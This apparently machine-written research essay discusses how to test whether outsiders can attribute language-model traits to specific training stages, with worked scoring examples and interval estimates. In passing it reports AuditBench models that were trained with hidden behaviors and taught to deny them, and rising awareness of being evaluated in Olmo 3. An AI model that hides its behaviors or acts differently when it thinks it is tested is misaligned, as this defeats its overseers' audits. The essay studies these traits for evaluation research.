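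Unpublished traits are a stronger safeguard, since there is no result to remember. The organizer could also privately retrain a lineage whose correct answer contradicts the published one. For example, a guesser who recalls how DPO affected sycophancy in the official Tülu 3 would get the direction wrong on the version retrained with Qwen responses. That experiment is now public too, so the organizer would need to train a new model.

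Choosing a guesser that finished training before the studies appeared is less reliable. Developers don't always disclose when training ended, and an older model may be worse at the task.

### One item worked through

Suppose the guesser sees outputs from an SFT checkpoint and from the final model, with DPO and RLVR hidden in between. The probe has 500 independent prompts for each model. The SFT checkpoint drops a correct answer under pressure in 60 cases, or 12%, and the final model does so in 160, or 32%. The 95% margin of error for the difference is

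1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 500) ≈ 0.05

so the rate rose by 20 points, give or take 5. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a change that large. But many different histories lead to the same two rates:

| Possible history | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO made nearly all of the change | 12% | 31% | 32% |
| RLVR made nearly all of the change | 12% | 13% | 32% |
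| The stages shared it equally | 12% | 22% | 32% |
| DPO overshot and RLVR partly reversed it | 12% | 45% | 32% |

Sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B Instruct roughly followed the first of these histories, but the guesser can't see the middle column. More data won't help. With 5,000 prompts for each model, the margin would shrink to about 1.6 points, but all four histories would still fit.

Bayes' rule shows what the guesser should do. For the two simplest explanations,

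P(DPO | rates) / P(RLVR | rates) = [P(DPO) / P(RLVR)] × [P(rates | DPO) / P(rates | RLVR)]

If a 20-point rise is equally likely under DPO and RLVR, the last ratio is 1 and the guesser should keep their starting odds. Seeing only these rates should make the guesser more confident in DPO only if they know that DPO produces rises of this size more often than RLVR does.

Other features of the outputs could change the odds. Suppose the trait rose only on questions with a checkable answer, and that past lineages showed this pattern in 70% of the rises caused by RLVR and 30% of those caused by DPO. A guesser who started at 40% for RLVR and 60% for DPO should then move to about 61% for RLVR. These frequencies are invented. Estimating real ones would require answer keys from many lineages, and without those estimates a guesser has to rely on intuition about which patterns go with which stage.

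### Detecting a change and naming a behavior

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this test in full. Several studies have recovered other facts about a model's training or behavior, often under blind conditions, and their results suggest how difficult it would be to name a training stage.

Detecting that something changed is the easiest of these tasks. In Richter and colleagues' test, an older and a newer version of a model answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring function rates each reply for a trait such as toxicity. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the scores differ. In the strict version of the test, each prompt multiplies the stake by

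1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)

where φ is a small network that has learned from earlier prompts how to tell the two versions apart. If the versions behave alike, the bets don't make money on average, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore stop and report a change as soon as it does.

Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from three open chat models. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the altered versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, with up to 2,000 samples per run. An auditor could use it to detect that a closed model's behavior had changed between two dates, but not to identify which training stage caused the change, because SFT, DPO or a new system prompt would all give the same positive result.

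Naming an unknown behavior is harder. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They implanted each behavior in some models with chat transcripts that demonstrated it and in others with invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviors, using either SFT or KTO, which also uses examples of what not to say. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behavior, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

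The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many plain-text openings for the target to continue. Many closed chat products don't allow prompts of that kind, so 35.5% is the better guide to what an outsider could do.

The agent's success rate varied widely with the training method. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and then with SFT against confessing, compared with 22.2% on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. In the harder group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A blind stage test that uses only one training recipe could therefore make the task look much easier or harder than it usually is.

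The agent never had to say how a model had acquired its behavior, and allowing ten guesses would make a test with only three or four stages to choose from trivial. But Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, so someone could rehearse the blind test on them. A guesser could see outputs from two models with the same behavior and try to tell which one was trained with KTO. That would test whether preference training leaves a detectable trace that SFT doesn't, though only for behaviors planted in short training runs.

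### Identifying the training data

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested whether a GPT-5 agent could work out what a model had been trained on. They gave it 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The agent could send up to 50 prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original. It identified the broad aim of the training for 39% of the models and most of the details for 1%. With only five prompts, an agent that also had information from the models' activations identified the broad aim for 91% and most of the details for 30%.

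The black-box agent did poorly even though it had the parent model for comparison, which outsiders rarely have. It also knew that the model had been fine-tuned and only had to describe the content of the fine-tuning. Ordinary post-training is probably harder to identify, because its data covers many subjects. When Minder and colleagues examined models with broad chat training, they found little or no trace of it, even in the activations.

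A trained classifier did better on an easier question, which was to identify the domain of a model's fine-tuning data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model twice on each of 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Each of the 36 resulting models answered 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe its morning routine. The classifier used only the text of the answers and named the right domain for 23 models (64%), compared with 20% by chance. The results are not fully independent because pairs of models share a dataset, and an interval that allows for this runs from 42% to 86%.

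Rane fixed the prompts, data splits and scoring script before training the models, and tested the classifier only on datasets it had never seen. The task is much easier when the classifier has already seen a model trained on the same dataset. In that case, it could name the exact dataset 94% of the time. A test for training stage needs a similar split between model lineages, because a classifier trained on Tülu 3 8B's checkpoints and tested on the 70B ones might recognize their shared post-training data instead of the type of training.

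All 36 models had a single round of SFT, so Rane's result concerns subject matter, not training stages. Detecting mathematics in a model's outputs doesn't show that RLVR put it there, since mid-training and SFT data also contain mathematics.

One-word answers can reveal the effects of training too. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026), Zhang, Jing and colleagues privately trained a copy of a small Qwen model to write better code. They looked for prompts on which the original model was almost evenly split between two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie", because a slight change in the weights could change its choice. They collected 5,664 one-word answers from the coding model and trained a fresh copy of the original on them.

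The new copy scored 51.2% on a coding test. A control copy, trained on the same words matched to the wrong prompts, scored 45.9%. The 5.3-point gain has a wide interval (1.2 to 9.6 points), but the effect recurred when the researchers trained new coding models and collected new answers. Answers from a science-trained model likewise helped most with science. The word choices therefore carried information about which ability the training had improved. Extracting this information required the exact public ancestor and further training, and the method doesn't identify which stage produced the improvement.

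### Tracing ancestry and individual documents

Kuditipudi's ancestry test checks whether the probabilities a suspect model assigns to texts correlate with the order in which another model was trained on them. It works because language models memorize recent examples better than older ones. The test gave p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of over 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models. A variant that uses only the suspect model's text can work with a few hundred tokens, but it involves repeating the last part of the original training on reshuffled data.

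The method also works on a single phase of training if the developer shuffled the data within that phase. It might therefore confirm that a suspect model went through a particular SFT run, but it wouldn't link that run to any trait. The tester needs the order of the training data, which developers of closed models don't publish.

Evidence about individual documents can survive later stages of training. Banaei and colleagues repeated OLMo 2 1B's mid-training with thousands of extra documents, choosing one from each matched pair by coin flip. They measured how well a model's probabilities separated the inserted documents from the ones left out, using AUC, the chance that an inserted document scores higher than one left out. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

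| Checkpoint | AUC |
|---|---|
| After mid-training | 0.767 |
| After SFT | 0.731 |
| After DPO | 0.708 |
| After RLVR | 0.697 |

The trace of mid-training faded through post-training but didn't disappear. This is encouraging for stage attribution because an early stage could still be visible in a finished model. But these figures depend on token probabilities and on a twin model that differed only in the inserted documents. Without the twin, standard methods stayed within 0.07 of chance. The figures also concern whether a document was in the mid-training data, not which stage produced a behavior.

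Banaei and colleagues also found a source of false attributions. Research papers that neither model had trained on also became more probable, because the inserted documents included many similar papers. This side effect was larger than the extra effect of training on a given paper. Stages can be confused in the same way when they share material, as Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data do, because outputs that resemble the shared material could come from either stage.

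### The closest attempts to name a stage

A few methods recover something about a stage, but each depends on information that a blind guesser wouldn't have:

- *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) has a language model read responses from successive points in training and describe what the training seems to reward. The model sees the responses in order, so it doesn't have to work out when a change happened.
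- *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model that went through two rounds of fine-tuning and then received extra training to say which round had introduced a given name. It was right 79.8% of the time on names held out from that extra training. An outsider can't retrain a closed model to answer such questions.
- Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement Provenance Inference*, infer whether a model's SFT data contained an original prompt or a version rewritten by another model. They need token probabilities and the base model, and they consider only SFT.

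The closest method that works from text alone detects signs of RLVR. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* that a model gives more uniform answers to prompts it met during RLVR than to new ones. Their detector samples several answers to a prompt, measures the edit distance from each answer to its nearest neighbor, and averages the smallest of these distances. A low average suggests that the prompt was in the RLVR data. The detector separated RLVR prompts from unseen ones better than earlier methods across several reasoning models.

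The detector starts from a model that has been through RLVR and identifies prompts, so it doesn't attribute a trait to a stage. It could still help in a blind test, because if a trait appeared mainly on prompts the detector linked to RLVR, a guesser would have some reason to favor that stage. The organizer would first have to check that prompts from the SFT data don't set off the detector too, since SFT can also make a model's answers more alike.

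## Scoring the guesses

Once the organizer reveals the labels, reporting only the share of correct guesses can mislead readers, because some stages are the right answer much more often than others and guesses about the same lineage tend to succeed or fail together.

In this invented example, a guesser names the training stage that produced the largest change for each of 40 items, which cover eight traits in each of five lineages. According to the answer key, that stage was SFT for 22 items, DPO for 10 and RLVR for 8. The guesser is right about 19 of the SFT items, 4 of the DPO items and 3 of the RLVR items.

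### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts every combination of true stage and guessed stage:

| True stage | Guessed SFT | Guessed DPO | Guessed RLVR | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (22 items) | 19 | 2 | 1 | 86% |
| DPO (10 items) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 40% |
| RLVR (8 items) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 38% |

Accuracy is the share of items guessed correctly, here 26 out of 40, or 65%. Answering "SFT" every time would score 55%, so the guesser got four more items right than that baseline.

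Balanced accuracy gives each stage equal weight by averaging the last column:

(19/22 + 4/10 + 3/8) / 3 ≈ 55%

Always answering "SFT" gets a balanced accuracy of 33%, because it is right about every SFT item and none of the others. Balanced accuracy shows the guesser's advantage more clearly, but it is also noisier. One more correct RLVR guess would raise it by about 4 points, compared with 1.5 for one more correct SFT guess.

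The columns show how often each guess was right. Of the 27 "SFT" guesses, 19 (70%) were right, but only half of the "DPO" guesses were. These figures are closer to what people need for a closed model, where they know the guess but not the true stage. They apply only if each stage is about as common among closed models as it was in the test.

A matrix can also show which answers the guesser confuses. Rane tested whether a classifier could identify the subject of a model's fine-tuning data from the model's text, and 4 of the 13 errors confused code with mathematics. Rane suggests that step-by-step, symbolic answers dominate both kinds of data. If guessers often confuse DPO with RLVR, the organizer could merge them into "after SFT". In the invented example, that raises balanced accuracy to 71%, compared with 50% for always naming SFT. The organizer has to decide on the merger before seeing the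 guesses, because merging afterward would be a way to improve a disappointing result.

The baseline should be chosen with the same care. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies a model's family from one-token answers, reports 59.5% accuracy against an 18.4% chance rate weighted by how common each family is. In the invented example, guessing at random in proportion to the true frequencies would score about 40%. Always naming the most common stage would score higher, so it is the fairer baseline.

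Control items need their own row and column, for "no change". The example leaves them out to keep the arithmetic short.

### Scoring probabilities

The answer form collects a probability for each stage, and the score for those probabilities should reward honesty. A scoring rule is proper if guessers get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score and the log score are both proper:

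Brier = Σ (p_k − y_k)²

Log = −ln p(true stage)

Here p_k is the probability given to stage k, and y_k is 1 for the true stage and 0 for the rest. Lower is better for both scores. The Brier score runs from 0, for complete confidence in the right stage, to 2, for complete confidence in a wrong one.

Suppose a guesser believes there is a 50% chance that the answer is DPO, 30% that it is SFT and 20% that it is RLVR. Reporting those numbers gives an expected Brier score of 0.62. Claiming to be certain of DPO gives an expected score of 1.00, because the guesser would be wrong half the time and would then score 2.

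The table applies both scores to the 40 invented items:

| Probabilities given | Average Brier | Average log |
|---|---|---|
| One third for each stage, every time | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 55% SFT, 25% DPO and 20% RLVR, every time | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 65% for the guessed stage, 17.5% for each of the others | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 100% for the guessed stage | 0.70 | Infinite |

The last two rows use the same 26 correct guesses, so accuracy is 65% in both. The guesser scores better than someone who knows only how common each stage is if it is suitably cautious, but worse if it is completely certain. A real test should take the frequencies in the second row from other lineages, since nobody knows them in advance for the lineages under test.

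The Brier score is safer for a small test. If a guesser gave the true stage a probability of 0.1% on one of the 40 items, that item alone would add 0.17 to the average log score. The log score is more useful when overconfidence is the main worry, but the form should then set a minimum probability, such as 1%.

### Crediting "cannot tell"

If a wrong answer scores no worse than "cannot tell", guessers do best by always naming a stage. Naboulsi cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that standard training and evaluation give language models the same incentive by rewarding a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

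When guessers name a single stage, the organizer can give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "cannot tell" and −1 for a wrong one. Naming a stage then raises a guesser's expected score only if they are more than 50% sure of it. The results should include the share of items answered as well as the accuracy on them, because someone who answers 10 of 40 items and gets 9 right has the same 90% accuracy as someone who answers all 40 and gets 36 right.

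When guessers give probabilities, the organizer can divide the "cannot tell" share equally among the other answers, as long as the guessers know this beforehand. The answer sheet shown earlier, for an item with DPO and RLVR hidden between two endpoints, becomes:

| Answer | Before the outputs | After the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 17% | 9% |
| DPO | 47% | 58% |
| RLVR | 37% | 33% |

The Brier score improves from 0.45 to 0.29 if the correct answer is DPO, and worsens from 0.65 to 0.79 if it is RLVR. Averaged over many items, the change in score measures how much the outputs helped, apart from what the guesser already believed. Someone who puts all their probability on "cannot tell" scores 0.67 on an item with three possible answers.

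Some items can't be assigned to a single stage, even in the answer key. The benchmark for *modelDNA* (2026), a tool for checking which model another one descends from, keeps ambiguous cases, such as compressed copies of a model, out of the main score and checks separately whether the tool declines to answer. An organizer can treat "unresolved" entries the same way. If either of two stages counts as correct, the organizer can add the probabilities assigned to them before scoring.

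### Lineages set the sample size

Suppose the guesser got 7, 6, 5, 5 and 3 items right in the five invented lineages, out of 8 each. The average is 65% and the standard deviation between lineages is 18.5 points. With five lineages, the 95% multiplier from the t distribution is 2.78, so the interval is

65 ± 2.78 × 18.5 / √5 ≈ 65 ± 23

or about 42% to 88%. Treating the 40 guesses as independent would give a narrower interval, from 50% to 80%.

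The wider interval is the right one for predicting how the guesser would do on a new lineage, because the test includes only five lineages. Traits from the same lineage share a base model, training data and a developer's habits, so a guesser who understands these may get several traits right for the same reason. Running more prompts makes each rate in the key more precise but doesn't increase the number of lineages.

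Scores within a lineage need the same kind of correction as repeated responses to one prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that in the extreme case, when a group's scores always agree, the group counts as a single observation.

The correction can change a conclusion. Rane also tried to identify the subject of the fine-tuning data from a model's weights and got 42% right, compared with 20% by chance. Treating the 36 predictions as independent gave an interval of 25% to 58%, which excludes chance. Resampling whole datasets widened the interval to 19% to 64%, so the result could be due to chance.

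Even corrected intervals are unreliable with very few groups. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of methods in economics, warns that the usual normal approximation can be poor when there are few groups, however many observations each contains. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval on simulated grouped questions, and only the interval from a Bayesian model of the groups was accurate at every sample size. With five lineages, the organizer should publish each lineage's count beside the interval.

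Both intervals in the invented example include 55%, the score for always answering "SFT". Comparing the guesser's score with that baseline within each lineage is a more sensitive test. Suppose SFT was the right answer for 6, 4, 5, 4 and 3 items in the five lineages. The guesser then beat the baseline by 1, 2, 0, 1 and 0 items, an average of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of 13. So this guesser may be no better than someone who always answers "SFT".

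If the spread between lineages stayed the same, testing ten lineages would reduce the margin on accuracy from 23 points to 13, and testing twenty would reduce it to about 9. Testing more traits per lineage might also help, because luck alone would produce a spread of about 17 points among lineages with eight guesses each. How much the extra traits would help depends on how much lineages really differ, which can't be estimated from invented numbers.

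### Seven lineages in the cooperation study

*Coopshift* reports figures on this for 21 checkpoints, three from each of seven lineages (base, SFT and one later checkpoint). Copies of each checkpoint played social dilemmas with one another for 200 rounds. In one of these, the public-goods game, each player either contributes points to a shared pool or keeps them. The players could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

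The trait is the "memory curse", a drop in cooperation when players can see more of the past. In the six games with two actions per move, the longer history lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 points in the base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 at the later checkpoint. SFT increased the drop by 6.9 points and the later stage by another 2.8.

The spread across the seven lineages implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points for the effect of SFT and −1.2 to 6.9 points for the effect of the later stage. The main result is that post-training amplified the memory curse, and most of the average increase was already present after SFT. It is unresolved whether the later stage adds anything on average.

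The lineages differ a good deal. In this table, a positive number means that the stage deepened the drop:

| Lineage | SFT, in points | Later stage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | +15.2 | −4.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | +16.2 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | +6.5 | +4.1 |
| InternLM2 7B | −5.3 | +0.5 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | +4.9 | +8.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +7.4 | +6.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | +3.7 | +2.0 |

(The Olmo 3 figure for SFT covers both SFT runs in the Instruct branch.)

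SFT increased the drop more than the later stage did in five of the seven lineages, though the two effects are too close to rank in Tülu 3. In InternLM2, SFT reduced the drop. A guesser who had studied only Olmo 3 and SmolLM2 would be far too confident about the other five lineages.

*Coopshift* also measured the sources of variation in the gap between base and SFT cooperation in two of the games. With the long history, about 90% of the variation was between lineages and only about 10% was between payoff settings within a lineage. Testing more payoff settings would therefore have done little to help the researchers predict the gap in an eighth lineage.

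Seven is also an upper limit, because the later stage differs between lineages. It is DPO in four lineages, reinforcement learning from human feedback in InternLM2 and Nemotron-Cascade, and another form of reinforcement learning in DeepSeekMath. So a rule about DPO can be tested on only four lineages. The study can't test a rule about RLVR after DPO, because it uses the DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 and leaves out their final models.

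### Shared data and shared teachers

Some of these lineages are also related. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists about 2.1 million SFT examples in Olmo 3's post-training data, at least 255,000 of them from Tülu 3's mathematics and coding sets. Nemotron-Cascade starts from a Qwen3 base model, and two other Qwen3 models generated the responses for about half of Olmo 3's DPO pairs. If Nemotron-Cascade and Olmo 3 both picked up a trait from Qwen3 models, it would look like agreement between two independent lineages.

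OLMo 2 wouldn't be a fully independent eighth case. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes that OLMo 2's SFT prompts come from Tülu 3's sources. Naboulsi's three lineages aren't fully independent either, because they come from only two base models and two post-training recipes.

Overlap of this kind can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five language models judge the same software packages. Their answers correlated at about 0.52, so the five provided only as much information as 1.6 independent judges. At that correlation, seven lineages would count as about 1.7 independent ones. The effective number for stage effects is unknown and may be much higher, since the seven lineages in *Coopshift* disagree so visibly.

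Evidence on how much relatedness matters is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more of the same mistakes if they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) compared 20 variants within one family. Variants that shared a data mixture had correlations only 0.01 higher, though all the correlations were already between 0.85 and 0.94.

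Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that closely related models can behave differently. They put a verdict on a moral question in the conversation, had the user push back, and measured how far each model moved. They also tried to predict which questions would move a finished model most. For Tülu 3 8B, predicting from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for how the model answered without pressure. Predicting from a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%.

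Huang and Cai measured 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, so a test can use more than seven. But the 30 lineages belong to 10 families, and many share a base model. A cautious organizer would calculate the interval twice, once grouping by family and once by lineage, and rely only on conclusions that hold both times.

### Testing rules on a new lineage

People who attribute traits to training stages usually rely on a rule, such as "preference training makes models agreeable". If someone worked out the rule from Olmo 3, its success on Olmo 3 is no evidence that it works elsewhere. The test has to use a lineage that was not used to design the rule, choose its threshold or decide which traits it covers.

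Trying many rules on the same lineages causes the same problem. A rule that does no better than chance at choosing between two stages in each of seven lineages still has a 6% chance of being right in at least six of them. Among 20 such rules, if their successes are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is 72%.

The usual remedy is to hold out one lineage at a time, build the rule on the rest, and score it on the held-out lineage. Related models have to be held out together, so holding out Tülu 3 8B also means holding out Tülu 3 70B and probably OLMo 2.

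A different check is to remove one lineage from the final score, which shows whether that group is responsible for the result. *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for recognizing related models, did this with each group in turn. Its main measure was 0.859 with every model included and stayed between 0.820 and 0.903 when any one group was removed. In the invented example, accuracy would fall to 59% without the best lineage and rise to 72% without the worst.

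### Common rules against published keys

Published results are enough to try out three common rules as an illustration, but not to validate them. The answers were already public, nobody guessed blind, and each rule is tried on only a few lineages, some of them related.

| Rule | Where it fits | Where it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy comes from preference training | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Official Tülu 3 8B | Right in one of two |
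| Fabrication comes from the last stage | None | Tülu 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 13B | Wrong |
| Evaluation awareness comes from reinforcement learning | The later rise in Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Its first appearance in the same model | Partly right |

The sycophancy row uses the probe from Blank and colleagues, in which the user objects to a correct answer. The result depends on which probe is used. DPO raised Tülu 3 8B's score from 84.8% to 92.0% on a benchmark Yang and colleagues ran that measures agreement with the user's opinions. Scored on that benchmark, the rule would be right about this lineage, which counts against it in the table. Huang and Cai's results support the rule less. In most of their lineages, models already gave way to users before post-training, and post-training then raised the average in some lineages and lowered it in others.

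For fabrication, SFT produced most of the rise in invented citations, and the last stage produced almost none. A related measure goes against the rule. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) checked factual claims written by Olmo 3 7B Instruct and found that a larger share were supported after RLVR than after DPO.

The correct answer for evaluation awareness depends on whether the question is which stage introduced it or which stage last increased it. In Bharadwaj and Kirk's counts of statements about possible tests, SFT introduced the statements and RLVR was the last stage to raise their rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* provides a second measurement, based on 3,000 responses per checkpoint to prompts from another benchmark, MASK. The table shows the share of responses with any sign of awareness, though most signs were weak or ambiguous.

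| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final Think model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

At 32B, SFT and reinforcement learning contributed about equally, and DPO did not lower the rate. At 7B, nearly all of the rise came with SFT, and the small increase after DPO could be sampling error. The rule therefore does better on the larger model.

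Guessing "SFT" every time would have scored well here, because SFT made the largest contribution to fabrication, introduced the statements about testing, and accounts for most of the average change in *Coopshift*. A rule that names another stage deserves credit only if it scores better than always guessing SFT.

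## Applying a tested method to closed models

Suppose a guesser beats the "always SFT" baseline on open lineages that played no part in designing the method. That score says something about a closed model only if the closed model resembles those lineages. If the guesser is right 80% of the time on models trained like the open ones and 40% of the time on other models, the expected accuracy on a closed model is

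0.8q + 0.4(1 − q)

where q is the chance that the closed model was trained like the open ones. With q at 0.5, the expected accuracy is 60%. Outsiders don't know q, so they can't use the blind-test score as their confidence in a claim about a closed model. They can check for particular differences, though, and weaken or drop the claim when a check fails.

### Differences in training

Open models with a checkpoint for every training stage mostly have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and the leading closed models are probably much larger. Researchers can check whether a claim is likely to extend to larger models by computing the stage effects at every size in an open family, and extend it only if the same stage has the largest effect at each size. Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3 fails this check, because 7B is the only size at which SFT clearly had the largest effect. An outsider can also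 run the probe on the smaller and larger models that a company sells. If only the larger model has the trait, results from 8-billion-parameter open models are weak evidence about what caused it.

The closed model's stages may also be unknown, or may feed into one another. OpenAI described five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training and often with many small adjustments that it had tested separately and then combined. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI describes a loop in which a reward favors a verbal habit, the habit spreads through the model's own outputs, and some of those outputs become SFT examples. A trait in such a model may come from both SFT and reinforcement learning. An outsider can accept "both" as an answer and ask a coarser question, such as whether the trait came from before or after post-training began.

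Another check is to look for a product setting where the trait is concentrated. OpenAI found that its "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response with that personality as without it. Users could have found a gap like that by switching the personality on and off. The gap alone doesn't show that training caused the trait, because the personality's system prompt includes a request for playful language. Researchers could give the same system prompt to an older snapshot, and any difference between the snapshots would then have to come from something other than the prompt.

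A closed model may also have learned a trait from a teacher model's responses, so an outsider can run the probe on likely teachers, including the company's earlier models. If a teacher shows the same unusual behavior on the same prompts, it is plausible that the closed model inherited it, but the results would look much the same if both models had learned it from the same web text.

### Differences in the product

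Many closed products hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary, so a key built from written-out reasoning, such as the one for Olmo's mentions of possible tests, can't be applied to them. The organizer has to rebuild the key from final answers alone and check that the stage labels stay the same. If the provider offers a reasoning-effort setting, the outsider should set it explicitly and test more than one level.

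System prompts are easier to check, because most APIs let a developer omit or replace them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI had explained the goblins, describes a small test in which several GPT models were asked ten times each whether goblins are good or bad. With no system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" every time. With the system prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it answered "good" every time, while GPT-5.2's answers barely changed. Because the same prompt can affect models so differently, an outsider should test each snapshot with and without it.

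A provider can also change a product's behavior without retraining anything. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three such changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive until the fix on April 10.
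- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to write less. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had begun editing code after less research and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms matched Anthropic's account, although the account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. Attributing the decline to a new round of training would have been wrong.

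Researchers can check this by sending the same tasks through the API, which Anthropic says the three changes did not affect. If behavior changes in the product but not in the API, the cause is most likely in the product. If the API's behavior changes too, it is less safe to conclude that the model itself changed, because serving changes can also affect the API, and even the same checkpoint can score differently through an API and on a local machine. Researchers can watch for this by running a small set of prompts on the same dated snapshot every week. The snapshot's weights are supposed to stay fixed, so any drift gives an estimate of how much behavior varies without retraining.

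### A trait that open models barely show

A method can pass all these checks and still have nothing relevant to validate it, because the open lineages may hardly have the trait. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied a Mandarin construction, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), that Chinese readers often regard as a sign of machine writing. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models through APIs and to 12 open checkpoints of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then counted the construction per 10,000 Chinese characters:

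| Source | Occurrences per 10,000 Chinese characters |
|---|---|
| Five API models | 2.38 to 8.68 |
| Human writers | 0.94 |
| Twelve open checkpoints | 0 to 1.41, with ten below 0.5 |

The two ranges of model results don't overlap. Most of the open checkpoints used the construction less than the human writers did, although the human texts answered different prompts and their count included a few forms that the models' count left out.

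Peng and colleagues also compared each open checkpoint with its parent. The changes below are per 10,000 characters of any kind. On the same scale, the API models range from 1.10 to 3.13.

| Family | Change at SFT | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | Not tested |
| Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | Not tested |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | Not tested |

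All seven changes are positive, but in OLMo 2 SFT and DPO together added about 0.20 to the rate of the habit, less than a fifth of the lowest rate among the API models. Even if the two stages had the same effects in a closed model, they would leave most of its rate unexplained.

The direction of the changes is also less certain than the seven-out-of-seven result implies. The base models received a plain question-and-answer layout and the later checkpoints a chat template, so the SFT changes are partly due to format. OLMo 2's rate rises at SFT, but it falls if answers that hit the length limit are excluded, and repetitive text accounts for much of MiMo's rate. The DPO changes don't involve a difference in format, but they come from only two model families, whose preference datasets share most of their prompts.

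Searching those datasets doesn't give a clear answer. In Tülu 3's data, 86 of the 271,958 chosen responses contained the construction, compared with 75 of the rejected ones. The relative difference is 14.7%, but that is only 11 responses, which could easily be due to chance. In OLMo 2's data, 253 chosen and 200 rejected responses contained it. After adjusting for length and for the share of Chinese text, Peng and colleagues found no clear difference in either dataset. The odds ratios were 0.95 (95% interval 0.67 to 1.33) for Tülu 3 and 1.04 (0.84 to 1.29) for OLMo 2.

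Reinforcement learning is another possible cause, but none of the 12 checkpoints come from after that stage. Peng and colleagues tested five reward models on answers in which the construction was correct but unnecessary. Three scored the original higher than a version reordered as "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Training with a reward model like these could plausibly make the construction more common, but nobody has shown that this happened in the five commercial models. The gap could also come from those models' size, their later training dates or the amount of Chinese in their training data.

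Peng and colleagues call their evidence observational and propose retraining from one SFT checkpoint with edited preference pairs, over several seeds. This experiment would show whether such pairs can produce the habit in an open model. It would be useful for closed models only if the retrained model's rate also rose into the range seen in closed models. A sensible rule is to run the probe on the closed model and the open lineages before attribution, and to stop if the closed model's rate is far outside the range that the open checkpoints cover.

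### Developers' disclosures as a second answer key

Developers sometimes explain where a closed model's trait came from, and an outsider can score earlier guesses against that explanation. This is a weaker check than one built from open checkpoints, because nobody else can repeat the developer's measurements and the developer decides which traits to explain and how much to publish.

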